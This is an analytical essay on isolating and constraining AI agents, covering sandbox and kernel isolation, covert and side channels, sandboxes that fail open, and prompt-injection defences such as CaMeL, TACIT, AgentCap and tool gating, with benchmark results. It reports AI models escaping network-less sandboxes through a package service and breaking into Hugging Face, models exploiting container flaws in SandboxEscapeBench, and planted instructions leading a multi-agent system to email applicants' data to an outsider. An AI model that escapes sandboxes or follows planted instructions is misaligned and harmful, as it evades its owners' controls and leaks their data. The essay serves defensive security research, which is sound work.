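In tests with normal workloads, programs isolated with gVisor or Firecracker caused the host to run more kernel code than ordinary processes did, so neither system takes the host's kernel out of the trusted computing base. The tests don't show how much kernel code an attacker could reach, which probably depends more on the limits on system calls.

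A separate machine isolates a program because the program no longer shares a kernel or processor with anyone else. The main cost is hardware. Agache and colleagues calculate that a server with a terabyte of memory could hold 8,000 of the smallest programs that Amazon's customers run, each of which would otherwise need its own machine. The machine's owner must still trust the network and whatever the program can reach through it. Disconnecting the machine removes that need, but people can still carry data in and out. gVisor's *Security Model* mentions a portable drive with harmful contents as one route of attack that its own design doesn't address.

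### What the seL4 proofs cover

Isolation at any of these levels fails if an attacker finds a flaw in the part everyone trusts. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tests whether AI models can do this. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, puts a model in a container with a known weakness, such as a wrong setting or a kernel flaw, and runs the container inside a virtual machine in case the model gets out. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), capable models can find and exploit these weaknesses. Because the testers planted the weaknesses, this result doesn't show how often real containers have them.

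seL4's developers have tried to prove that their *microkernel* (a kernel reduced to a few essential functions) has no security holes. They wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and used a computer to check a proof that it does exactly that. According to seL4's summary, the machine code for two processor families, ARM and 64-bit RISC-V, implements the specification "and nothing more". The proofs also cover integrity (nobody can change data without permission) and confidentiality (nobody can read it without permission). The developers say the proofs seL4 relies on exclude whole classes of error, including writing past the end of a block of memory.

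One part of the proof connects the specification to the kernel's C code. Automatic tools carry out a second part, which connects the C code to the machine code. An earlier paper, *seL4*, had to assume that the compiler worked correctly, but the second part removes that assumption on the processors it supports.

If version B of the mail assistant ran on seL4 without any right to use the network, the proofs would rule out most kernel bugs as a way for it to get online. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong:

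- About 340 lines of handwritten ARM assembly code could contain an error.
- The 1,200 lines that start the kernel could leave it in a bad state.
- The hardware could be faulty, or somebody could have tampered with it.
- A device that writes directly to memory could overwrite the kernel.
- A program could learn a secret from how long something takes, because the confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing.

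The assumptions matter, for example, because some devices can write directly to memory. These writes bypass the kernel's checks, so they break Anderson's rule that the system must always invoke the reference monitor. The project therefore tells developers to verify the driver software for any device that can make such writes.

The seL4 developers argue that a short list of assumptions is an advantage because people can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. That seems right, but the list applies only to the kernel. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified, because the proofs cover only particular configurations. A verified kernel also doesn't guarantee an isolated system. If the mail assistant's developers mistakenly gave it permission to use the network, even a perfect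 kernel would let it do so.

### Channels nobody counted

A proof that no path exists also depends on what counts as a path. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. He assumed that the system already prevented all unauthorised access, but still found many ways to leak data. The program could save the data in a file for its owner, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also send a message by varying its load on the computer, which another program could detect from changes in performance. Lampson called this last type a *covert channel*, because nobody intended it to carry information.

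Lampson considered a rule of "total isolation", under which the program may not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical, since a program calls on the kernel merely by running, for example when the kernel shares out processor time. He proposed instead that the kernel control what the program puts into each channel, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. This requires a complete list of channels, and he doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed possible only by slowing the system unreasonably.

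Lampson suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding option. How much this helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, leaking a one-gigabyte inbox would take about 250 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes.

A covert channel needs a program that deliberately sends information. In a *side channel*, the program with the secret does not deliberately send it, but an attacker infers it from the program's effect on shared hardware. Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws made public in 2018, let programs use side channels to work out the contents of memory they were not allowed to read.

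Agache and colleagues concluded that no single layer of a system could stop all side-channel attacks on the processors of the time. Amazon's countermeasures include turning off a feature that lets two programs share a processor core at the same time. Firecracker relies on other parts of the system to guard against side channels through power use and temperature. gVisor offers no general protection against hardware side channels either, and its developers caution that virtual machines may not reduce the danger.

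A separate machine protects better against side channels because strangers' programs no longer share a processor. This closes the channels that depend on sharing it, including any that researchers have yet to discover, whereas engineers who leave the programs together have to find each channel before they can block it. This is one of the best arguments for removing a path instead of guarding it, although it applies only to the hardware that the programs no longer share.

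### Permitted services

A program without an internet connection can still reach the internet if it is allowed to use a service that has one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 AI models got out of sandboxes without internet access through a package service that had it, then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Developers often let agents use services that have their own network connection, because agents need them to install software or fetch code. InfoQ (2026) argues that each approved service becomes part of what an agent can attack. Ordinary software uses a service only as its programmers intended, but an agent can look for other uses. A service that uses its connection on behalf of a program without one may be a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into misusing its authority for another.

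Miller's cautious estimate of authority, which follows every arrow in the graph, makes this risk visible in advance:

```
sandboxed program -> package service -> internet
```

The sandboxed program has no direct connection to the internet, but the estimate includes the pair (program, internet) because the service might pass anything along.

Lampson's remedy is *transitivity*, the rule that if a confined program calls a program the owner doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. A package service that downloads whatever it needs must therefore be trustworthy enough to refuse every other use of its connection. If it isn't, the owner can disconnect it and let it supply only packages already stored. The first option relies on a filter inside the service, while the second removes the connection altogether but makes any package that wasn't stored unavailable.

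### Sandboxes that are silently absent

Sometimes a program can run outside a sandbox without exploiting a flaw, because it was never put in one. GitLab, a platform for software developers, runs AI agents' jobs in a sandbox made by Anthropic. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox works only if its software is installed and the job has permission to set it up. If the sandbox can't start and isn't required, the job runs without it, which engineers call *failing open*.

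A missing sandbox is easy to overlook because the agent works as usual without it. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured denying access by default partly to avoid such unnoticed failures.

Even when the sandbox starts, the set-up commands run outside it, with access to credentials belonging to the person who started the job. GitLab warns that anyone who can edit a project's agent configuration file can influence what runs in another user's environment. An owner who knows only that "the agent is sandboxed" might not realise that the set-up commands are exposed.

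A team with a deadline might understandably prefer running a job without a sandbox to not running it at all. In June 2026, a change to GitLab's default settings stopped agent jobs from starting if the sandbox was on, according to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026). Projects with customised settings were unaffected, but new projects on the defaults could not run these jobs until GitLab released a fix.

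An owner who needs the isolation can require the sandbox and accept that the job will occasionally stop. The job could also check at run time that the sandbox is in place. It would begin by attempting a harmless connection that the sandbox should refuse, and stop if the connection succeeded.

The same problem can arise when engineers update many machines and a change fails to reach some of the machines. Agache and colleagues report that Amazon replaces each Firecracker host's entire software image instead of patching it in place. Ten years of experience had taught the company that software on many machines becomes inconsistent if people keep modifying it.

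### One flaw compared with many mistakes

The risk that a filter lets a forbidden action through grows with the number of attempts, whereas an isolation flaw either exists or doesn't. If there is a 5% chance that a sandbox has a flaw the agent can find, the chance of an escape can't exceed 5%, however often the agent tries. A filter that misses 0.1% of forbidden actions is safer at first, but if the attempts are independent, its risk passes 5% at the 52nd attempt.

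This comparison favours isolation for an assistant that can try many times, but nobody knows the true chance of a flaw, and that chance changes over time. A better model may find a flaw that earlier ones missed, and an update may introduce a new one.

An escape can also do far more damage than a message the filter misses. The missed message may reveal one email, while an agent that gains control of the host's kernel may be able to read everything on the machine. Other machines that run the same version of the kernel have the same flaw. If each of a thousand machines has a 5% risk of an escape, there could therefore be a 5% chance of losing all of them, instead of the near certainty of losing about 50.

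Using several layers can reduce this risk. Young and colleagues explain that a program that exploits a bug in gVisor's Sentry gains control of only a heavily restricted process and must still get past the host's protections. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* calls gVisor a two-layer sandbox. If each layer had an independent 5% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. The layers are not fully independent, though, because both run on the same processor and depend on the same host kernel.

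### Whether structural prevention failed or was never there

Under a strict definition, structural prevention can't fail. An escape is an execution path to the forbidden action, so if one occurs, the system either never had structural prevention or had lost it before the escape.

That answer is sometimes useful. If a GitLab job ran without its sandbox, the remedy is to require the sandbox, and nobody needs to look for a bug in it. If a package service had an internet connection all along, its owner needs to change the design, and better isolation between the program and the kernel would not have helped.

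The claim that a breached system was never isolated becomes an excuse when its designers had assured people that the path was missing. A customer who relied on a container cares little whether its isolation "failed" or "was never present". A defender of filters could equally claim that any filter which missed a message was never correct. A fair comparison uses either perfect versions of both approaches or the versions that engineers actually build.

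A claim of isolation should be judged mainly by whether the designers stated its conditions beforehand. The seL4 project says that its proofs assume no device overwrites the kernel. If a faulty network card overwrote it, the project could fairly reply that the proof still stood, because owners had been able to check for this danger. Designers who add a condition only after an escape cannot make this defence, because a claim that is amended whenever it fails can never turn out false, and so gives owners no reason to expect safety.

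Even a careful list of conditions may leave out a channel nobody has thought of, as Lampson feared. If an agent escapes through such a channel, the designers should say the isolation failed, since the owner could not have known to check for it.

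## What AI agents lose when a path is removed

Isolation suits a program whose job never includes the forbidden action, but version B of the mail assistant, which can't send mail, is useless to an owner who wants help answering mail. General-purpose agents have this problem with almost every tool they use. Sending a message is right when the owner has asked for a reply and wrong when a stranger has emailed to ask for the contents of the inbox, so developers can't solve the problem by permanently removing the send function. Several recent designs instead remove the path for one task, or one step of a task, and restore it when the agent legitimately needs it.

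These designs address prompt injection, mainly the indirect form, in which an attacker puts an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model reads during a legitimate task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a hostile request by the user.

Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, chat and travel tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a version with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks.

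### Planning before reading the mail

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, makes an agent decide what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose that the owner of the mail assistant asks it to send Dana the meeting time from Tom's latest email:

1. A *privileged* model receives the owner's request but not the email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
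2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls in it.
3. When the plan needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the email to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the answer inherits the labels.
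5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The plan might look like this:

```
email = latest_email(sender = "Tom")
time  = quarantined_model("When is the meeting?", email)
send_email(to = "Dana", body = time)
```

If Tom's email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return a wrong value for "time". The plan has one sending step, to Dana, and the interpreter won't add another. During this task, no execution path leads from Tom's email to a new tool call, so CaMeL provides structural prevention against whoever wrote the email.

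The email can still cause Dana to receive a false meeting time or a line of abuse. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that untrusted data can select among the branches of a plan, though it cannot create new ones. If the plan says "if the meeting is urgent, also tell the manager", the email can also influence whether the interpreter tells the manager.

Fixing the plan isn't enough when the owner asks the assistant to send an invoice to the address in Tom's email. The plan then takes its recipient from text that an attacker may have written. The policy check in step 5 has to catch this, for example by refusing to send a private document to anyone whom its labels don't list as a reader. That check is a filter, so CaMeL uses structure to fix the sequence of actions and a filter to control the data that goes into them. (Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels "capabilities", but a label describes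 a piece of data and does not let anyone use a resource.)

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. But its results vary a lot between models. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, it completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of the tasks in each of the benchmark's four areas. With Google's gemini-2.5-pro, it completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

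Because the plan exists before the agent acts, engineers can also check it first. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects the violation only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a diagram of states and searches it for any route that breaks the policy. If it finds one, it describes the route to the planning model, which can repair the plan before any tool runs.

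CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about what must eventually happen, such as a rule that the agent must close every ticket it opens. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce such rules, but a search of the whole plan can show whether some route ends with a ticket still open. However, the search treats a loop as if it could end at any point, so it may reject some harmless plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, still need CaMeL's checks at run time.

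### Untrusted text that becomes an instruction

CaMeL's guarantee depends on keeping outside text away from the model that writes the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this separation can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL correctly. In the systems they studied, one agent delegates work to others, and each agent treats the message it receives as a request from its user. If the first agent includes text from a database in that message, the receiving agent's planner treats the text as a trusted instruction.

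Researchers built a system of three agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An instruction planted in the database caused the last agent to write a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents followed the same plans they would have followed without the attack. No part of the system broke its own rules, but the system as a whole had an execution path to the forbidden action.

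On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The second rate is low, but one would expect a similar rate from a good filter. An attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the three-agent example shows. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for untrusted data, which the receiving planner cannot read. No attack in their tests succeeded after this change. Agents also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

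### Hiding tools until the task needs them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a simpler way to remove a path for part of a task. An agent usually sees all its tools at every step. The paper's method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, shows it only the tools it needs next and hides a risky tool until a trusted source has authorised its use. For example, the send function never appears when the owner asks for a summary of an email, but when the owner asks for a reply, it appears once the system has confirmed the recipient.

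Each tool comes with a description of what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts authorise it. The system searches for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A read-only tool has a risk of 0, one whose effects are easy to reverse has a risk of 1, and one that sends, deletes, shares or pays has a risk of 4. The developers choose λ, the weight on risk. With their default of 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system prefers any risk-free route of up to eight steps over that one step. It then hides the next tool on the chosen route if that tool is risky and an authorising fact is missing. Instead, it offers a tool that can establish the fact, such as one that asks the user to confirm the recipient. If no trusted tool can do so, the system stops and asks for help.

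Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark of 182 tasks and 100 tools. For the main comparison they used a simple program in place of a language model. It obeyed every planted instruction whose tool it could see, which made it a worst case:

| Tools the agent sees | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **All of them** | 100% | 100% |
| **Those whose descriptions match the request** | 100% | 100% |
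| **Those that could run at this point** | 100% | 75% |
| **The next one on the shortest route** | 100% | 25% |
| **The next one, if low-risk or authorised** | 100% | 0% |

Seven language models gave the same results for the last two methods. The gating method made the models process about 17% more text, because it sometimes added a confirmation step, but it did not reduce the number of completed tasks. With λ set to 0.5, however, the system kept choosing risky shortcuts that it then blocked, and the share of completed tasks fell to 89%.

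Iyer and Babu conclude that the probability of misuse is zero when a tool is absent from the model's list. This is true almost by definition, provided that the software running the tools refuses calls to hidden ones. A model can still write the name of a tool that isn't on its list, so the zero probability depends on a filter that checks each call against an allowlist that changes at every step, although this rule is simple enough to apply without error.

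The benchmark is also weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the 25% in the table reflects their decision to put a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks they attacked. They have not yet tested the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo. When they let planted text forge an authorising fact, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time.

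More seriously, the method doesn't check how the agent uses a tool once the tool appears. In one of Iyer and Babu's examples, the owner asks the assistant to reply to Dana's email about the budget. Reading the email confirms the recipient, because the system takes the sender's address from verified data, but it also exposes the model to any instruction in the text. When the send function appears, the model could use it to write to somebody else. Iyer and Babu explicitly exclude this misuse from their guarantee, so for an assistant that has to send replies, the zero covers only the time before it is ready to send.

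### Code that a compiler can reject

Agents increasingly act by writing short programs that call several tools, and a compiler can check these programs before they run. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built a system called TACIT on this idea. The agent writes its programs in Scala, a language whose compiler can track the capabilities available to each piece of code. These are object capabilities of the kind Miller defends, and a restricted mode of the language removes the features that would let code forge or conceal one.

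Sensitive data reaches the program in a sealed wrapper. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but only a *pure* function, meaning one that holds no capabilities and so can't write a file, use the network or print anything. The result stays sealed. For the mail assistant, the rule might work like this, in simplified code:

```
inbox.map(text => countWords(text))      accepted, and the count stays sealed
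inbox.map(text => network.send(text))    rejected before anything runs
```

If the agent prints a sealed value, the agent's owner sees the contents on the screen, but the main language model receives only a row of asterisks. To summarise an inbox, the agent can pass it to a separate trusted model, whose answer is also sealed. The main model can therefore organise work on data that it never reads.

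Odersky and colleagues tested whether two models would reveal passwords and other secrets from a software project. Each model faced 120 trials with planted instructions and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets directly or tried to get them by deception. With the wrapper, neither model revealed any secrets. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of the 131 trials, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 11. The result with the wrapper therefore did not depend on how well the developers had trained each model to refuse.

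Agents completed about as many tasks when they wrote Scala as when they called tools in the usual way. On simulated customer-service conversations, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with Scala. On a set of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with the usual tool calls. Someone also has to write the typed library that the agent works through. The reusable part took about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred more.

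Most of the same researchers extended the idea in *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where a program can contain a gap with a description of the result needed there. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code against the variables and tools available at that point, then accepts or rejects it as a whole. In one example, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns the wrong type of result. An ordinary interpreter might subtract the 50 before it detects the error, but LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100.

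Agents solved fewer tasks with LACUNA than with ordinary tool calls. On a customer-service benchmark of 392 tasks, the model deepseek-v4-flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 points. A weaker model solved 29.1% with LACUNA, down from 33.2%, and in one area the compiler rejected 89% of the code it wrote. Rejected code can do no harm, but the agent makes no progress until it writes code the compiler accepts.

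Zhao and colleagues also compare both systems with CaMeL on AgentDojo. The percentages are completed tasks, and the last row for each model gives the number of successful attacks:

| | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini-high: banking** | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| **Office work** | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| **Workplace chat** | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| **Travel** | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
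| **Successful attacks** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **gemini-2.5-pro: banking** | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| **Office work** | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| **Workplace chat** | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| **Travel** | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| **Successful attacks** | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each system faced roughly 950 attacks per model, so all three stopped at least 99% of them. They differed much more in how many tasks they completed. With o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate on the office tasks was 28 percentage points lower than CaMeL's, though Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' results comparable. The table doesn't include an agent without a defence, so it can't show how many tasks each system kept the agent from completing. CaMeL's figures also come from its original paper rather than new runs under the same conditions.

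An attacker can still exploit actions that these designs permit, as happened in the attack that succeeded against TACIT. A user asked the agent to book one hotel, and somebody had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which the benchmark counted as a success for the attacker. TACIT's rules allow public reviews to reach the user, so the compiler didn't block the quotation. Zhao and colleagues likewise accept that LACUNA can't stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task legitimately grants.

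Neither system relies on the compiler alone. TACIT checks file paths and network addresses against permitted lists while a program runs. The compiler check also filters which code may run, as the verifier does in software fault isolation.

### A permitted payment to the wrong person

Suresh and Gao argue that limiting an agent's tools isn't enough when an attacker can manipulate the arguments of a permitted call. Their example is an agent that needs a payment tool for the legitimate purpose of paying bills. If a planted transaction record supplies the attacker's account number, the agent makes a permitted kind of payment to the attacker.

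The AgentCap system puts a check between the agent and its tools. For every call, the agent must declare a purpose from a fixed list. The system checks that the purpose is allowed, that the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and that the call wouldn't give it a forbidden combination of rights, such as reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders. It also checks where the important arguments came from. The agent may pay an account whose number appears in the owner's request, even if the number also appears in a document, but it may not pay one whose number appears only in untrusted text.

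If a call passes, AgentCap issues a signed token for that action and resource. In the example policy for payments, the token lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. AgentCap thus uses a filter to decide when to issue a narrow capability. The declared purpose adds little protection against a deceived model, because the model chooses what to declare. The check on the source of the arguments adds more.

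Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, with 1,054 attacks. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Attacks that succeed without AgentCap | Attacks that succeed with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o on AgentDojo** | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
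| **GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo** | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| **GPT-4o on InjecAgent** | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| **GPT-5.4 on InjecAgent** | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some aimed only to make the agent write something in its reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Some used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, and others used a source that the policy didn't mark as untrusted. The zeros for GPT-5.4 are strong results, but each comes from a single run against a fixed set of attacks, without the adaptive attackers that Nasr and colleagues used.

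AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which implements the idea of shutting down an assistant after repeated refusals. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with each refusal or other suspicious event, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. Below 0.3, the agent loses all its rights. Each normal action closes 1% of the gap to a perfect score. Under the example policy, a payment requires a score of at least 0.8, so one mistaken refusal at the starting score would block payments until the agent had completed about 79 normal actions.

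### Policies nobody can write in advance

All these designs need somebody to state what the agent may do. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. That is a fair procedure, but the owner of a general-purpose assistant doesn't have a list of everything they will ask for, so a rule that suits their current requests may block a reasonable one later.

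Even a written policy can contain mistakes that are hard to see. Suresh and Gao's analysis tool found that an agent in their customer-service example could never delete a customer's record, because one rule required a step before deletion and another made that step incompatible with deletion. Mistakes like this at least cause visible failures, but an argument that the policy's author forgot to protect causes no trouble until someone exploits it.

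Progent, an earlier alternative, has a language model write a policy for each request as it arrives. When Suresh and Gao ran it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it completed 68.0% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. They found that its policies often blocked legitimate calls because they allowed only values the model had anticipated. CaMeL's planner has a similar difficulty because it must decide what to do before it knows what the email contains.

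These results are the best argument for judgement at run time. Whether the assistant should send a message can depend on what an earlier message contained, which nobody knew when they wrote the policy or the plan. A person or a model that sees the proposed message in context can take this into account. But a model that reads the context can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in it.

### Asking the owner

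The owner is often the best judge of whether a message should go out, so many agents ask for approval before taking a risky action. Odersky and colleagues object that frequent requests cause *confirmation fatigue*, in which people stop reading the requests and approve them automatically. They offer no measurements, but simple arithmetic shows why the number of requests matters.

Suppose the mail assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful. The owner will receive a harmful request about once every 20 days, after roughly a thousand harmless ones. If by then they read only one request in five, the harmful one has an 80% chance of getting through.

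Developers can use a classifier to approve routine actions so that the owner sees fewer requests. Suppose the classifier approves 45 of the 50 daily requests and wrongly approves 1% of the harmful ones. The owner now sees five requests a day and might read four of them properly. Together, the classifier and the owner stop 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79%, of harmful requests, compared with 20% before. An imperfect filter can therefore make the system safer by letting the owner concentrate on the cases that need attention. The benefit disappears if an attacker learns to make harmful requests look routine, because the owner then never sees them. Yang's AgentTrust is a more cautious design because it can send unclear cases for review.

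Structural limits reduce the number of requests without that risk. If the assistant has no send function while it writes a summary, the owner doesn't need to approve or refuse anything. The designs can still include approval where it is useful. Risk-Aware Causal Gating asks the user to confirm a recipient when no other trusted source can, and TACIT's library could run extra checks whenever a program uses a capability.

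Developers can combine these measures. An assistant might hide the tools a task doesn't need, commit to its plan before it reads any mail, check the source of each recipient's address and ask the owner about unclear cases. Odersky and colleagues recommend putting a sandbox around TACIT in critical systems, because its compiler can't check the outside programs that an agent starts.

As with isolation, layers help most when they fail independently. Gating, CaMeL's policies and AgentCap's check on arguments may not, because all three depend on trustworthy information being correctly identified. If the mail software wrongly marks a forged sender address as verified, all three may accept it. An approval request that displays the same address as "verified" could mislead the owner too.

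### Five requests to the mail assistant

How much structural prevention costs depends on how much of a task the owner's request settles in advance. The table applies the rules of these systems to five requests:

| The owner's request | What the system can rule out before reading the mail | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **"Summarise today's mail"** | All sending | Nothing about sending |
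| **"Tell Dana that Tuesday is fine"** | Every message except one to Dana with that text | Whether the address is Dana's |
| **"Answer Dana's question about the budget"** | Every message except one to Dana | Which figures Dana may see |
| **"Send the invoice to the address in Dana's email"** | Every message except one with the invoice | Whether the address is genuine |
| **"Do whatever Dana asks"** | Very little | Almost everything |

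For the first two requests, the owner loses almost nothing when paths are removed. Version A's filter would have to examine every message the assistant tried to send, while CaMeL's plan for the summary contains no sending step. The filter is mainly useful for recording attempts.

The third request needs both approaches. A fixed plan keeps the reply from going to a stranger, but an instruction in Dana's email might change what the reply contains. A policy could block the reply from including any document that Dana has no right to read, but it couldn't check whether a permitted figure correctly answered her question.

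In the fourth case, the address comes only from Dana's email, so AgentCap would refuse to use it. The owner could check and confirm the address, which would make it part of a trusted request. This is a little less convenient for the owner, but only they could have known whether the address was right.

The last request requires the assistant to treat someone else's text as an instruction, which these defences prevent. CaMeL's planner can't write a useful plan because it never sees the email. A system such as TACIT could let the email guide the assistant within a fixed set of capabilities, but anyone who could write as Dana could then use every capability in that set. The owner could give the assistant only capabilities whose effects are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. The assistant could then prepare whatever Dana asked for, but the owner would have to read the draft and send it.

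## How a learning system responds to refused and missing actions

The mail assistant may behave differently when a filter refuses its messages than when it has no send function. A refusal can teach it that sending is possible but that something stopped this attempt, and it might then reword the message or stop trying to send anything. Without a send function it gets no such signal, though it may still look for another way to reach the recipient. Researchers have compared the two situations most directly in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

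### Four ways to handle a forbidden choice

A reinforcement-learning program, usually called an agent, gives each action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. It then makes the actions that earned rewards more likely. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods that guarantee safety into three groups:

- *Action masking* gives forbidden actions a probability of zero before the agent chooses.
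- *Replacement* lets the agent choose, then swaps a forbidden choice for a permitted one, which may be random or fixed in advance.
- *Projection* swaps a forbidden choice for the closest permitted one.

A *penalty* is weaker than all of these. The designers reduce the agent's reward whenever it chooses a forbidden action, which discourages the action but doesn't stop it.

Suppose that the mail assistant would wait with probability 0.2, write a draft with probability 0.3 and send a message with probability 0.5, and that the policy forbids sending. Masking removes "send" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5. The table shows how likely each action is to take place under each method:

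| | Wait | Draft | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No restriction** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Masking** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Replacement by a random permitted action** | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| **Replacement by "wait"** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Projection, if drafting counts as closest to sending** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Penalty, before the agent has learned from it** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Replacement and projection are filters, because they change an attempted action. Masking is closer to structural prevention, because the agent never attempts the forbidden action, but the system must still work out at every step which actions to mask. Krasowski and colleagues use the same safety check for all three methods, so if the check wrongly approved an action, none of them would stop it.

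### What masked agents don't learn

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared masking with penalties in a simple strategy game about gathering resources. At each step the agent has to pick a unit to command, but most squares on the map contain no unit that it controls. A random pick is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, of which 0.01 did best or joint best on every map. They also trained agents with a mask and then tested them without it. A score of 40 meant that the agent had solved the task:

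| Map size | Masking | Penalty of 0.01 | Mask in training but not in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 × 4** | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| **10 × 10** | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| **16 × 16** | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| **24 × 24** | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the result depended on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, agents stopped picking invalid units but also scored nothing, which Huang and Ontañón attribute to a lack of exploration. With a penalty of 0, the game ignored invalid picks, and on the largest map agents still made about 198 of them in a game of at most 200 steps.

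The agents that lost their mask kept some useful behaviour, but they picked an invalid unit between 64 and 165 times a game on average. The arithmetic of learning explains why. Suppose that the mail assistant writes a draft and earns a reward of 1. A common learning rule then changes the score behind each action's probability in proportion to these numbers:

| | Wait | Draft | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
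| **Without a mask** | −0.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| **With "send" masked** | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

While the mask is in place, the rule doesn't change the score for "send", however long training lasts. The assistant doesn't send, but it hasn't learned to avoid sending, so it may start as soon as someone removes the mask.

Learning from refused actions has a drawback too, according to Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. One of their test environments is Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The action for descending a staircase does nothing in most places, so agents trained without a mask learned to avoid it. Because their neural networks treat similar situations alike, the agents also avoided it on staircases, where they needed it. The probability of descending there fell from 1 in 43 to less than 1 in 10,000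 within 50 million frames of play.

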